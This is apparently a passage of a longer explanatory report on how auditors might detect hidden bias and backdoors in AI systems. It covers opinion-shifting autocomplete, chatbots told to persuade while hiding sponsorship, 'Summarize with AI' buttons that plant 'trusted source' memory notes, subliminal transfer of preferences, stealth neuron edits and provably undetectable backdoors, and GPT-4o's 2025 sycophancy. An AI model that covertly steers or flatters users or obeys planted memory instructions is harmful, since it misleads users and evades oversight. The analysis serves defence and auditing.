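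The lean was large, since 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side. Assuming a balanced assistant would support each side half the time, a tester could have detected the lean from about 30 suggestions, with the 0.1% false-alarm rate and 90% chance of detection used earlier. The participants missed it because they saw only a few suggestions and were busy writing.

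Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, published two further experiments in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and an assistant that favoured it shifted their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. The list had a weaker effect, so new information alone doesn't explain the shift.

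Even the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the assistant's view. These people chose not to accept suggestions, so they may differ from the others in ways the comparison can't rule out. But if the result is right, a monitor that searches finished essays for the assistant's words would miss part of the assistant's influence.

The second experiment covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The team measured opinions weeks before the writing task, which removes the main weakness of the 2023 study, and found the same kind of shift. Neither warning some participants about the bias beforehand nor telling others afterwards reduced the shift. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

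Other studies have found that awareness offers little protection. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people who recognised that a chatbot was politically biased were influenced as much as people who didn't. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real personal conflicts with a flattering chatbot. A label saying that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but did not reliably change the chatbot's effect on how right they felt.

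Taddeo and colleagues (2019) treat an attack as successful if nobody notices it. An attack that shifts opinions can apparently succeed even when the victim notices, so the attacker mainly needs to hide the lean from people who could remove it, such as the assistant's developer. It is uncertain how much the attacker gains, because the writing experiments measured opinions only shortly after the task. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that flipping an election takes "20,000 people in Pennsylvania", but the experiments did not involve voting.

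### Selling books through a chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measures how much influence an attacker gives up by hiding. The researchers had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored all promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

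Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and which books the system had favoured. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no steering.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Average identification score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
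| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hiding the persuasion roughly halved its effect, from 41 points above chance to 21, and nearly halved the identification score. The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, but with about 400 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a reduction of up to about 12 points.

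The chatbots rarely lied. They mostly praised the sponsored books, tailored the pitch to the customer and added caveats to the alternatives. When they weren't told to hide their aim, their descriptions of sponsored books were also about 67 words longer than those of other books. Anyone with the transcripts and the list of sponsored books could easily have measured this difference, but each shopper saw only one conversation and didn't have the list.

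The experiment involved cheap books and a single session, so it may not predict how people buy a car or a pension. It also tested assistants whose operator wanted the bias, but a company usually doesn't control the assistant that might recommend its product.

### Instructions hidden behind a button

Some companies have already tried to influence assistants they don't control. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant and fills in a request for a summary. The button also adds an instruction, for example to remember the company "as a trusted source". Many assistants keep notes about their users between conversations, and an assistant that saves this instruction as a note may favour the company in later answers.

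Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses rather than criminals, and they came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. One sold security products. Some used free tools that add the button to a website, so the technique takes little skill or money. This supports Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that real attackers choose the cheapest method.

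Microsoft counted attempts and does not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. It says that the results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The count also doesn't measure how common the practice is, because it comes from links in emails and the buttons are mostly on websites.

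A researcher could measure the effect fairly easily by saving the instruction in one account, leaving another account empty, and asking both the same few thousand questions. Users can also find the cause, since most assistants let them view and delete saved notes. Microsoft, which sells email security, advises companies to search their traffic for links that contain words such as "remember" and "trusted source". An attacker could avoid those words, but users could still read the saved note.

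### A preference learned from numbers

An assistant can also acquire a preference without any readable instruction. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preferences from text that seems unrelated to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in detail in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

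Researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then took a student, a copy of the same original model that had not been told to love the animal, trained it on 10,000 of the remaining answers, and asked it many times about its favourite animal. Before training, the student named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it named the wolf in up to 50.4% of answers when every question came with the model's default system prompt, which calls it Qwen. With a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

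*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains why this can happen. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start from. The teacher's preference moves its weights a distance ε in some direction Δ, to θ₀ + εΔ. Training on the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights by a small amount δ. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

|δ|² − 2ε(δ·Δ),

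where δ·Δ measures how far the student moved in the teacher's direction. If that is positive and the step is small enough, the whole expression is negative, so the student has moved closer to the teacher. It learns to produce similar numbers and picks up some of the preference along with them. This explanation assumes that the two models start from the same weights.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the model's weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when the team trained all the weights. With the default instruction and a very small add-on, the student named the wolf in only about 1% of answers, less than before training. The students also had to see the same general instruction in testing as in training. Without it, the 50.4% fell to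 12.9%. A company that trains and runs its assistant with one fixed instruction would already meet this condition.

Some animals did not transfer at all, and Llama 3.1 learned nothing from the numbers. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them, so nobody outside the company can check whether LoRA explains those results too.

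Ordinary text can also carry a preference, and is a more likely way than numbers to influence a shopping assistant. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a preference for one animal to paraphrase text without changing its meaning. Student models trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, despite strict filtering. The preference also transferred when the text contradicted it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the result with a preference for tigers in Llama 3.1, which had not picked up a preference from numbers.

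*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that people and language models that check such training data see little or no sign of the preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) built artificial sequences based on how often a biased teacher used each number, and these passed on 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the teacher's own sequences. Much of the signal was therefore in simple frequencies, so a defender who has an unbiased model might detect the preference by comparing the frequencies in the data with that model's.

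In the cases described here, the preferences were for animals, trees or bands, and the researchers controlled both models. A seller would need to get text from a suitably biased model into a developer's training data, and would have little control over how strong the resulting preference was. Many developers train models on other models' output for ordinary reasons, so a preference could also pass from one model to another by accident.

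### What a three-point lean is worth

If an auditor can't find a preference in the training data or a saved note, they have to look for it in the assistant's answers. Suppose people ask an assistant a million times which of two watches to buy, and it recommends the first 53% of the time instead of 50%. That moves 30,000 recommendations from the second manufacturer to the first.

The value of a recommendation is hard to estimate. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) followed volunteers who shared their web browsing and their conversations with assistants. After an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had shown no recent interest in it, that person was 4.3 percentage points more likely to search for the brand within a week, 2.4 points more likely to visit the brand's own site, and 1.0 point more likely to visit a retailer's page for it.

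At those rates, 30,000 extra recommendations bring about 720 people to the manufacturer's site and 300 to retailers' pages. If one in ten of these visitors buys a watch and each sale earns $20, the manufacturer makes about $2,000. If all 30,000 recommendations led to a sale, it would make $600,000. The true figure is probably much closer to $2,000, although someone who asks which watch to buy may be readier to spend than the people in the study. A lean this small is therefore useful to an attacker mainly when the product is expensive or the assistant gives an enormous number of answers.

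Even the lower estimate is uncertain. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, the company that runs the panel of volunteers, and they do not disclose the panel's size. They had no data on purchases, and they could not rule out that some people were already becoming interested in a brand when the assistant named it.

An auditor who suspects the first watch, and knows that the normal share is 50%, needs

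n = (3.09 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 1.28 × √(0.53 × 0.47))² / 0.03² ≈ 5,300 answers

for the same false-alarm rate and chance of detection as before. A computer can ask the question 5,300 times and count the names, with no human judgement of any answer. If the auditor has no suspect and checks 1,000 pairs of products for a lean in either direction, he needs about 10,600 answers per pair to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 0.1%. The total is about 10.6 million, which is expensive but possible for a large company or a regulator.

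Measuring the effect on customers takes more effort. Salvi and colleagues chose groups of 400 people to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in what people bought. To detect a difference of 3 points with the same reliability, they would have needed about 4,400 people per group.

The buttons that Microsoft found would barely change an assistant's overall totals. Suppose one user in a thousand has clicked such a button, and the assistant now always recommends the first watch to that user. The overall share rises from 50% to 50.05%, and an auditor sampling from all users' answers would need about 19 million of them to detect the change. Testing from a fresh account would never reveal it, because that account has no saved note. But the change is large for the affected users, and any of them could discover it by reading the assistant's saved notes.

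### What a neutral assistant would recommend

The formula above uses 50% as the correct share, but in practice nobody knows what it is. If an honest assistant might recommend the first watch anywhere between 45% and 55% of the time, nobody can show that 53% is wrong, however many answers they collect.

Salvi and colleagues knew their baseline because they chose the sponsored books at random, so a good book was as likely to be sponsored as a bad one. Real sponsors are not a random selection, because the company that pays for promotion may also make the best watch or the worst one.

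An even split is fair only if the products are equally good. An even split between opinions would give a fringe theory as much support as an established fact. Anyone can look up market share and opinion polls, but an assistant that followed them would help popular products and opinions stay popular. Jakesch and colleagues cite early research in which the opinions in GPT-3's output matched dominant public opinion in the United States, which people elsewhere might not consider neutral.

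An assistant's own past behaviour is the most practical baseline, because an auditor can measure it exactly. A shift from 50% to 53% shows that the assistant has changed, but not whether either share is fair. The developer may have improved the model or accidentally introduced a fault, as OpenAI did when ChatGPT became too flattering in 2025.

Perhaps an assistant is neutral if its recommendations depend on the customer's needs and the product's qualities, whatever percentage of recommendations each product gets. One assistant might recommend the first watch 53% of the time because it suits slightly more runners, and another might do so because the manufacturer paid for the recommendations. Their answers could be identical, yet most customers would object only to the second assistant.

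An auditor can test for part of an assistant's brand bias without deciding which watch is better. The auditor describes two watches, asks for a recommendation, then swaps the brand names and asks again. An assistant that judges only by the descriptions will pick the same description both times, so each name will win exactly half the time. A brand's record of reliability is a legitimate reason to prefer it, so the auditor would have to allow for that. The test works less well for political questions, where swapping two parties' names often turns a true statement into a false one.

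Somebody also has to decide which influences are legitimate. Developers know their systems best, but some are experimenting with sponsored content and would be judging a source of their own income. A government could set the rules for products much as it does for advertising, but if it also decided which opinions an assistant should favour, it could introduce its own bias. Jakesch and colleagues call for a wider democratic debate about what opinions a well-designed model should produce, but don't suggest who should settle it.

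Salvi and colleagues propose separating recommendations from commercial goals and letting independent auditors inspect the instructions that companies give their models. This works without agreement on the correct share, because the auditors look for the influence directly. An inspection would have exposed the book-selling chatbots at once, but it would not reveal a preference that a model had learned from lists of numbers.

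## Hidden changes to a model's weights, and the proof that some cannot be found

An auditor who reads a model's instructions learns nothing about its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into an answer. Anyone who can edit the finished model can change some of these numbers without poisoning data or retraining the model. Mathematicians have calculated how likely such a change is to pass the owner's tests. Cryptographers have proved that in some models no practical examination can find the change, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

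### One neuron for one input

*On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Higham and Gorban, 2020) describes an insider, such as a disgruntled member of a software team, who can edit a model but has never seen the owner's validation set. In a stealth attack, the insider tries to make the model give a chosen answer to one input, the trigger, without changing any of its answers on the validation set. *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) extends the mathematics and tests the attack on image classifiers.

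A neural network turns each input into a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. A neuron multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and activates only if the total passes a threshold. Its weights therefore define a direction, and it activates only for points that lie far enough in that direction. In a stealth attack, one neuron's weights are set to point towards the trigger, and whenever that neuron activates, it pushes the network to the attacker's answer.

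Such a neuron would often respond by accident if the space had few dimensions. Suppose it responds to everything within 60 degrees of the trigger's direction. That range covers a third of all directions in two dimensions and a quarter in three, but only about one in 50 trillion in 200 dimensions. If the attacker picks the trigger's direction at random in a 200-dimensional space, the neuron will almost certainly not respond to any input the owner tests.

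Tyukin and colleagues turned this into a formula. Suppose that all the points lie in a ball of radius 1, that the attacker picks the trigger's point at random from the ball, and that the validation set has M inputs. The attack then succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − M · (1/(2γ))ⁿ.

Here γ, which the attacker sets below 1, is the share of the trigger's own signal that another input can produce without activating the neuron. In the proof, the triggers that would fail because of any one validation input all lie in a smaller ball, with a radius of at most 1/(2γ). A ball's volume is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so the smaller ball fills at most (1/(2γ))ⁿ of the space. M validation inputs can therefore rule out at most M(1/(2γ))ⁿ of the space.

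With γ = 0.9, 20 dimensions and 2,500 validation inputs, the attack works at least 98% of the time. The owner would need about 127,000 inputs to bring the success rate guaranteed by the formula down to zero. Each extra dimension multiplies that number by 1.8, so with 40 dimensions the owner would need about 16 billion.

The formula assumes the attacker can find a real input that lands exactly on the chosen point. The later work allows for a miss, α, measured as a share of the point's distance from the centre. The table gives figures from the published version, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2023), for 200 dimensions, 2,500 validation inputs, γ = 0.9 and a trigger a third of the way from the centre of the ball to its edge.

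| Miss (α) | Guaranteed success, any validation set | Guaranteed success, random and well-spread validation set |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 99.0% |
| 10% | none | 88.6% |
| 20% | none | 14.8% |

These are lower limits, and a real attack may do much better. But they show that the attacker's precision matters a lot unless the validation inputs are well spread.

### Tests on image classifiers

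In their experiments, Tyukin and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's neuron produced no output for any image in the validation set. In a network that classifies small colour photographs, with 1,000 validation images, 13 of 20 attacks succeeded. In a network that reads handwritten digits, with about 2,500 validation images, all 20 attacks succeeded when they added a neuron. When they overwrote an existing neuron instead, which leaves the network's size and structure unchanged, 17 of 20 succeeded.

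The photograph network probably resisted the attack better because its space had fewer useful dimensions. The attacked layer produced 128 numbers, but for a typical image only about nine were nonzero. When the team restricted the attack on the digit network to fewer dimensions, its successes also fell, to 10 of 20 with an added neuron and 8 of 20 with an overwritten one. They returned to 20 and 17 when the team placed the trigger twice as far from the centre.

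Overwriting works because large networks have spare neurons. In the photograph network, the team could remove any one of 85 neurons in the layer without changing any answers on the validation set.

A deviation on a single input is as rare as possible, but whether it is also plausible depends on the trigger. The altered photographs looked much like the originals, while the altered digits looked noticeably different. The experiments treated pixel values as exact real numbers, whereas ordinary image files round them to whole numbers and a camera adds much larger errors. Inputs very close to the trigger also activate the neuron, but nobody has shown that this margin is wide enough for the attack to work when someone stands in front of a camera.

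The team suggest four safeguards. Owners can give the network narrower layers, remove neurons it doesn't need, or make precise triggers require a lot of computation. They can also take a hash of the model, a short fingerprint calculated from all its weights, and check it while the model runs. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so this check works however well the trigger is hidden. It is the closest equivalent to Symantec's advice to list every driver on a machine. But the owner has to take the fingerprint before the attacker gets to the model.

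### The same edit in a language model

Several of the same researchers applied the method to language models. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) mainly wanted a way to correct a model's answer to one prompt without changing its other answers. Making such an edit secretly is an attack. It takes only a few runs of the model and no training data, and in many cases a laptop is enough.

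In their version of the bound, the chance that a random prompt sets off the edited neuron is at most 2^(−(1+d)/2), where d is the intrinsic dimension, which measures how easily the points for different prompts can be separated. If d is 20, at most one prompt in about 1,400 sets off the neuron, and if d is 40, at most one in about 1.5 million does. The team found that d was usually much lower than the number of dimensions in the model, and highest about halfway through its layers.

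They tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and two other models, making 1,000 edits from each of two collections of factual prompts. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the collection activated the edited neuron. The model's other answers still changed slightly, largely because the edit had replaced a neuron that was slightly useful.

The trigger can be an ordinary question with particular typing errors, or one with an unrelated sentence before it, and a tester is unlikely to try either. An attacker gains little from controlling one answer in a chatbot, but could gain a lot in a system that can run code or delete records.

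These bounds all assume that the owner tests the model only on a fixed set of inputs. A more determined owner could look inside the model for neurons that never activate on the validation set. Many of them would be harmless, but the owner could examine each one. The bounds do not guarantee that the attack would escape this kind of inspection.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a backdoor could stay hidden under any examination. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a key that it can use to get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. It could then sell this service to applicants.

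Their definition uses a game in which a coin toss decides whether an examiner receives an honestly trained model or one with a backdoor, and the examiner has to say which it is. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test does better than guessing by more than a negligible margin. A test is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The definition covers efficient tests that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't rule out detection by an examiner with unlimited computing power.

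Nobody can prove outright that a backdoor is undetectable. Researchers instead prove that anyone who could detect it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently. The 2022 work contains three such results.

| What the examiner has | Models covered | What he cannot do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to any inputs he chooses | Any classifier | Find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original | One-way functions exist |
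| All weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine neurons and random first-layer weights | Tell the backdoored model from an honest one | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| All weights and training data | The same kind of network with ReLU neurons, a common type | Tell the backdoored model from an honest one | Sparse PCA is hard |

Digital signatures depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. Finding an input that reveals the backdoor would be as hard as forging a signature for an examiner who can only query the model. This guarantee is much stronger than a stealth attack's because it also holds against an examiner who searches cleverly for the trigger.

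That guarantee covers every classifier, but it doesn't hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights. They might well notice an extra part that checks signatures. They still couldn't trigger the backdoor without the key, but they would have good reason to reject the model.

The two results for an examiner who reads the weights are much stronger but apply only to networks whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so that only the last layer learns. The attacker runs the normal training program on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. Lattice problems involve finding short distances in grids with many dimensions, and cryptographers use them to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Sparse PCA involves deciding whether a large table of random numbers contains a faint pattern confined to a few columns.

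This also affects programs that certify a classifier as safe against small changes to its input. If an efficient program certifies an honest model of one of these kinds, it must almost always certify the backdoored version too, because otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart. That second certificate would be false, since a small change to any input can flip the backdoored model's answer. The program can avoid this mistake only by refusing to certify the honest model as well.

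Owners often train a model further on their own data, and they might hope this will destroy a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers as before but gradient descent no longer changes it. This change is poorly hidden, because an owner would want to know why training had no effect.

### How far the proof reaches

Hardly anyone uses a network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights for serious work today. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out another weakness in the cosine version. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so the backdoor gives the attacker no advantage.

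Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for deeper networks that avoids this weakness. The result requires a random, fixed first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers from a limited range. Whoever holds the key can change any input substantially while the network treats it as almost the same. In a test on pictures of clothing, the network placed an ankle boot and its altered version much closer together than it placed two ordinary ankle boots.

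Honest networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker knows where they are, and he leaves almost no trace in the weights. Even with unlimited computing power, an examiner gains only a limited advantage in telling the two models apart, though it is not always tiny. The advantage shrinks with the square root of the compression, so if the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, the advantage is up to about 10 percentage points, ignoring smaller factors in the formula.

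Work on more ordinary models is more realistic but offers weaker guarantees. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in finished image classifiers, including modern types. They prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a copy of the original with random noise in its weights. The proof does not cover comparison with the original itself, which is the comparison an owner would like to make. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies related ideas to modern image networks but has a formal proof only for an idealised setting.

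The backdoors in Choudhary and colleagues' experiments also lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If the original classifier was right 90% of the time, an owner could detect the largest drop with about 280 labelled images and the smallest with about 7,900, given a 90% chance of detection and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The owner would need to know the original's accuracy, and someone who downloads a model from a stranger usually doesn't know it.

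For language models, the theory is further from practice. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 proof that covers some language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is far too slow to use. Even the models without a backdoor in that proof have to contain scrambled programs, so a backdoored model looks normal only when compared with other very unusual models. Nobody has proved that an attacker could hide a backdoor this way in the weights of an ordinary chatbot.

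### Scanning for backdoors

Most attackers would not use cryptography, and a scanner might catch a cruder backdoor. Neural Cleanse, a scanner for image classifiers, takes each possible answer in turn and searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier give that answer for other images. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the rest, the scanner reports a backdoor. This works well when the trigger is a small patch, but it can miss a trigger spread across the whole image.

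Choudhary and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse and two other scanners on their backdoored classifiers. The scanners scored 0.12 on average, where 0 is no better than guessing. If that score is the gap between the shares of backdoored and clean models that a scanner flags, one that flags 10% of clean models would flag about 22% of these backdoored ones. In a public collection of 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored this way, the scanner would flag about 22 backdoored models and 9,990 clean ones, so only about one flagged model in 455 would have a backdoor.

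Those figures are for an attack designed to evade scanners, and cruder backdoors should be easier to find. Language models are harder to scan than image models in two respects. A scanner can adjust an image's colours gradually and measure how the answer changes, but it can't gradually change one word into another. A language model can also produce any text, so the scanner has no short list of possible answers to check.

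How an attacker plants a backdoor also limits how well he can hide it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers triggers that follow a rule, such as a writing style, so blocking one trigger doesn't stop the next. An attacker who plants the rule only through the labels of poisoned training data can't give it cryptographic protection. The model has to learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples can learn it by the same method.

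Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched this result. When the rule was learnable, both attacker and defender succeeded, and when it was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance. But the defender needs examples of the trigger and may have none until somebody has used the backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover how to discover that a model has a backdoor, or attackers who edit the weights directly.

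### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A model's owner may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see.

The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and always gets 20 + 30 wrong. The user can draw a random number, say 47, ask for 20 + 47 and 30 − 47, and have the program add the two results. All three steps go right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 500 times with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct. The user doesn't have to ask for 20 + 30 directly or know which inputs the program gets wrong.

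Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for some prediction models and need only the model's answers. The true answers must nearly follow a simple pattern, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a short series of yes-or-no questions. The methods work however maliciously the model was built, as long as it is accurate on average.

A drug dose that depends almost linearly on a few facts about the patient might meet this condition. But the owner could perhaps train his own model for a problem that simple, and the method is useful only if it costs less than doing so. For a more complex task, such as summarising a contract, it is hard to see how anyone could replace the request with random ones whose answers combine into the right summary. The team call their results preliminary.

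Another defence runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. The 2022 work proves that this can cancel a backdoor if the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan a larger change, and adding enough noise to cancel that change could make the model useless.

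### What an owner can still do

The proofs rule out a scanner that catches every backdoor in every model. A clean scan therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe, but a scan that finds something is still useful evidence. The likelihood that a particular model has a backdoor depends on who could have altered it and what they stood to gain, and the proofs don't raise that likelihood.

Some of the best evidence about whether a model has a backdoor lies outside the finished model. In the backdoors that an examiner cannot detect by reading the weights, the attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a client could supply those numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the company training the model ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Such proofs currently take far more computing than the training does. They are also better suited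 to a client who is only renting computers than to one who relies on the company to decide how to train the model.

The word "undetectable" also applies only to examining the model, and using a backdoor leaves other traces. Suppose the bank makes 10,000 loans a year, of which about 300 normally default, give or take 17 by chance. If the company sells its service to 200 people who never repay, the bank will notice the extra defaults, but ten such borrowers would fall within the normal variation.

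Suppose one of the ten confesses and gives the bank his application as it was before and after the change. If the backdoor is the kind that hides from someone who reads the weights, the difference between the two versions reveals the key. The bank could then prove that the backdoor exists by making the same change to other rejected applications and seeing the model approve them.

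## Faults without an attacker: Claude and ChatGPT in 2025

The traces a backdoor leaves when it is used help only if somebody notices them. Accidental faults give some idea of how likely that is. Such a fault can change a model's answers as little as an attack would, but nobody is hiding it, and the developer has good reason to find it. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of a fault that their tests had missed.

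### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The faults were in the software and servers that run the models, not in the weights, so checking a hash of the weights would not have detected them.

One fault sent some ordinary short requests to servers Anthropic was preparing for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could read up to a million tokens at once. A user's follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so a few people got bad answers repeatedly while most noticed nothing.

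Another fault was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The remaining fault affected how Claude picks its words. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random from the more likely ones. The shortcut it used to find those sometimes dropped the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had masked this problem until August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

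| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Nonsensical tokens | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not stated |
| Lost tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | About 26 August to 12 September | Not stated |

The worst hour was on 31 August, two days after a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more of them to the wrong ones. *9th September 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes an earlier company notice that refers to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. But about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even if only 0.8% of requests are misrouted, each independently of the others, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance that at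 least one will be.

### Why it took a month

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

Anthropic's own tests had not detected the problem. The company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that makes an error and then corrects it will pass a test that only checks whether the finished program works.

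A small fault is also hard to find in an overall score. Suppose that Sonnet 4 answered 80% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 70% on the wrong ones (Anthropic gives no such figures). In early August, when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, the overall score would have dropped by only 0.08 percentage points. A tester would have needed about 4.8 million answers to detect that, with the 0.1% false-alarm rate and 90% chance of detection used earlier. In the worst hour, the tester would have needed about 12,000. In either case, a tester who scored each group of servers separately would have needed only about 330 answers from the faulty group.

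The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints pointed to no single cause. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic did not at first connect the sharp rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's routine change. The fault that lost tokens was especially hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear when an engineer switched on the debugging tools.

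Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read conversations, particularly those that users have not sent in as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the answers people were complaining about. Loosening these rules would make faults easier to find, but it would also expose the private conversations of people who had never agreed to it.

Specific examples and patterns in users' reports eventually helped Anthropic isolate the faults. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and added a check for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers the public uses and to build better tools for tracing a complaint to its cause.

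### An update that users liked

More sensitive tests of the same kind would not have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, the score a model is trained to raise. People sometimes rate an answer more highly because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

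The update did well on OpenAI's standard test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. But the A/B test measured, among other things, thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped train the model. A model that has learned to please people will please them in a test too, so the result was weak evidence that the update was an improvement. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked it. An engineer who checked a calculation by repeating it on a second computer infected with fast16 would have had the same problem.

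OpenAI did have a better standard of correctness in its Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages flattery. But no test in the release process measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not identify flattery as the reason. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good ratings and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

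The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's general instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The flattery was probably quicker to find than Claude's misrouting, which lasted a month, because the update reached everyone who used GPT-4o and a person could recognise flattery in a single conversation.

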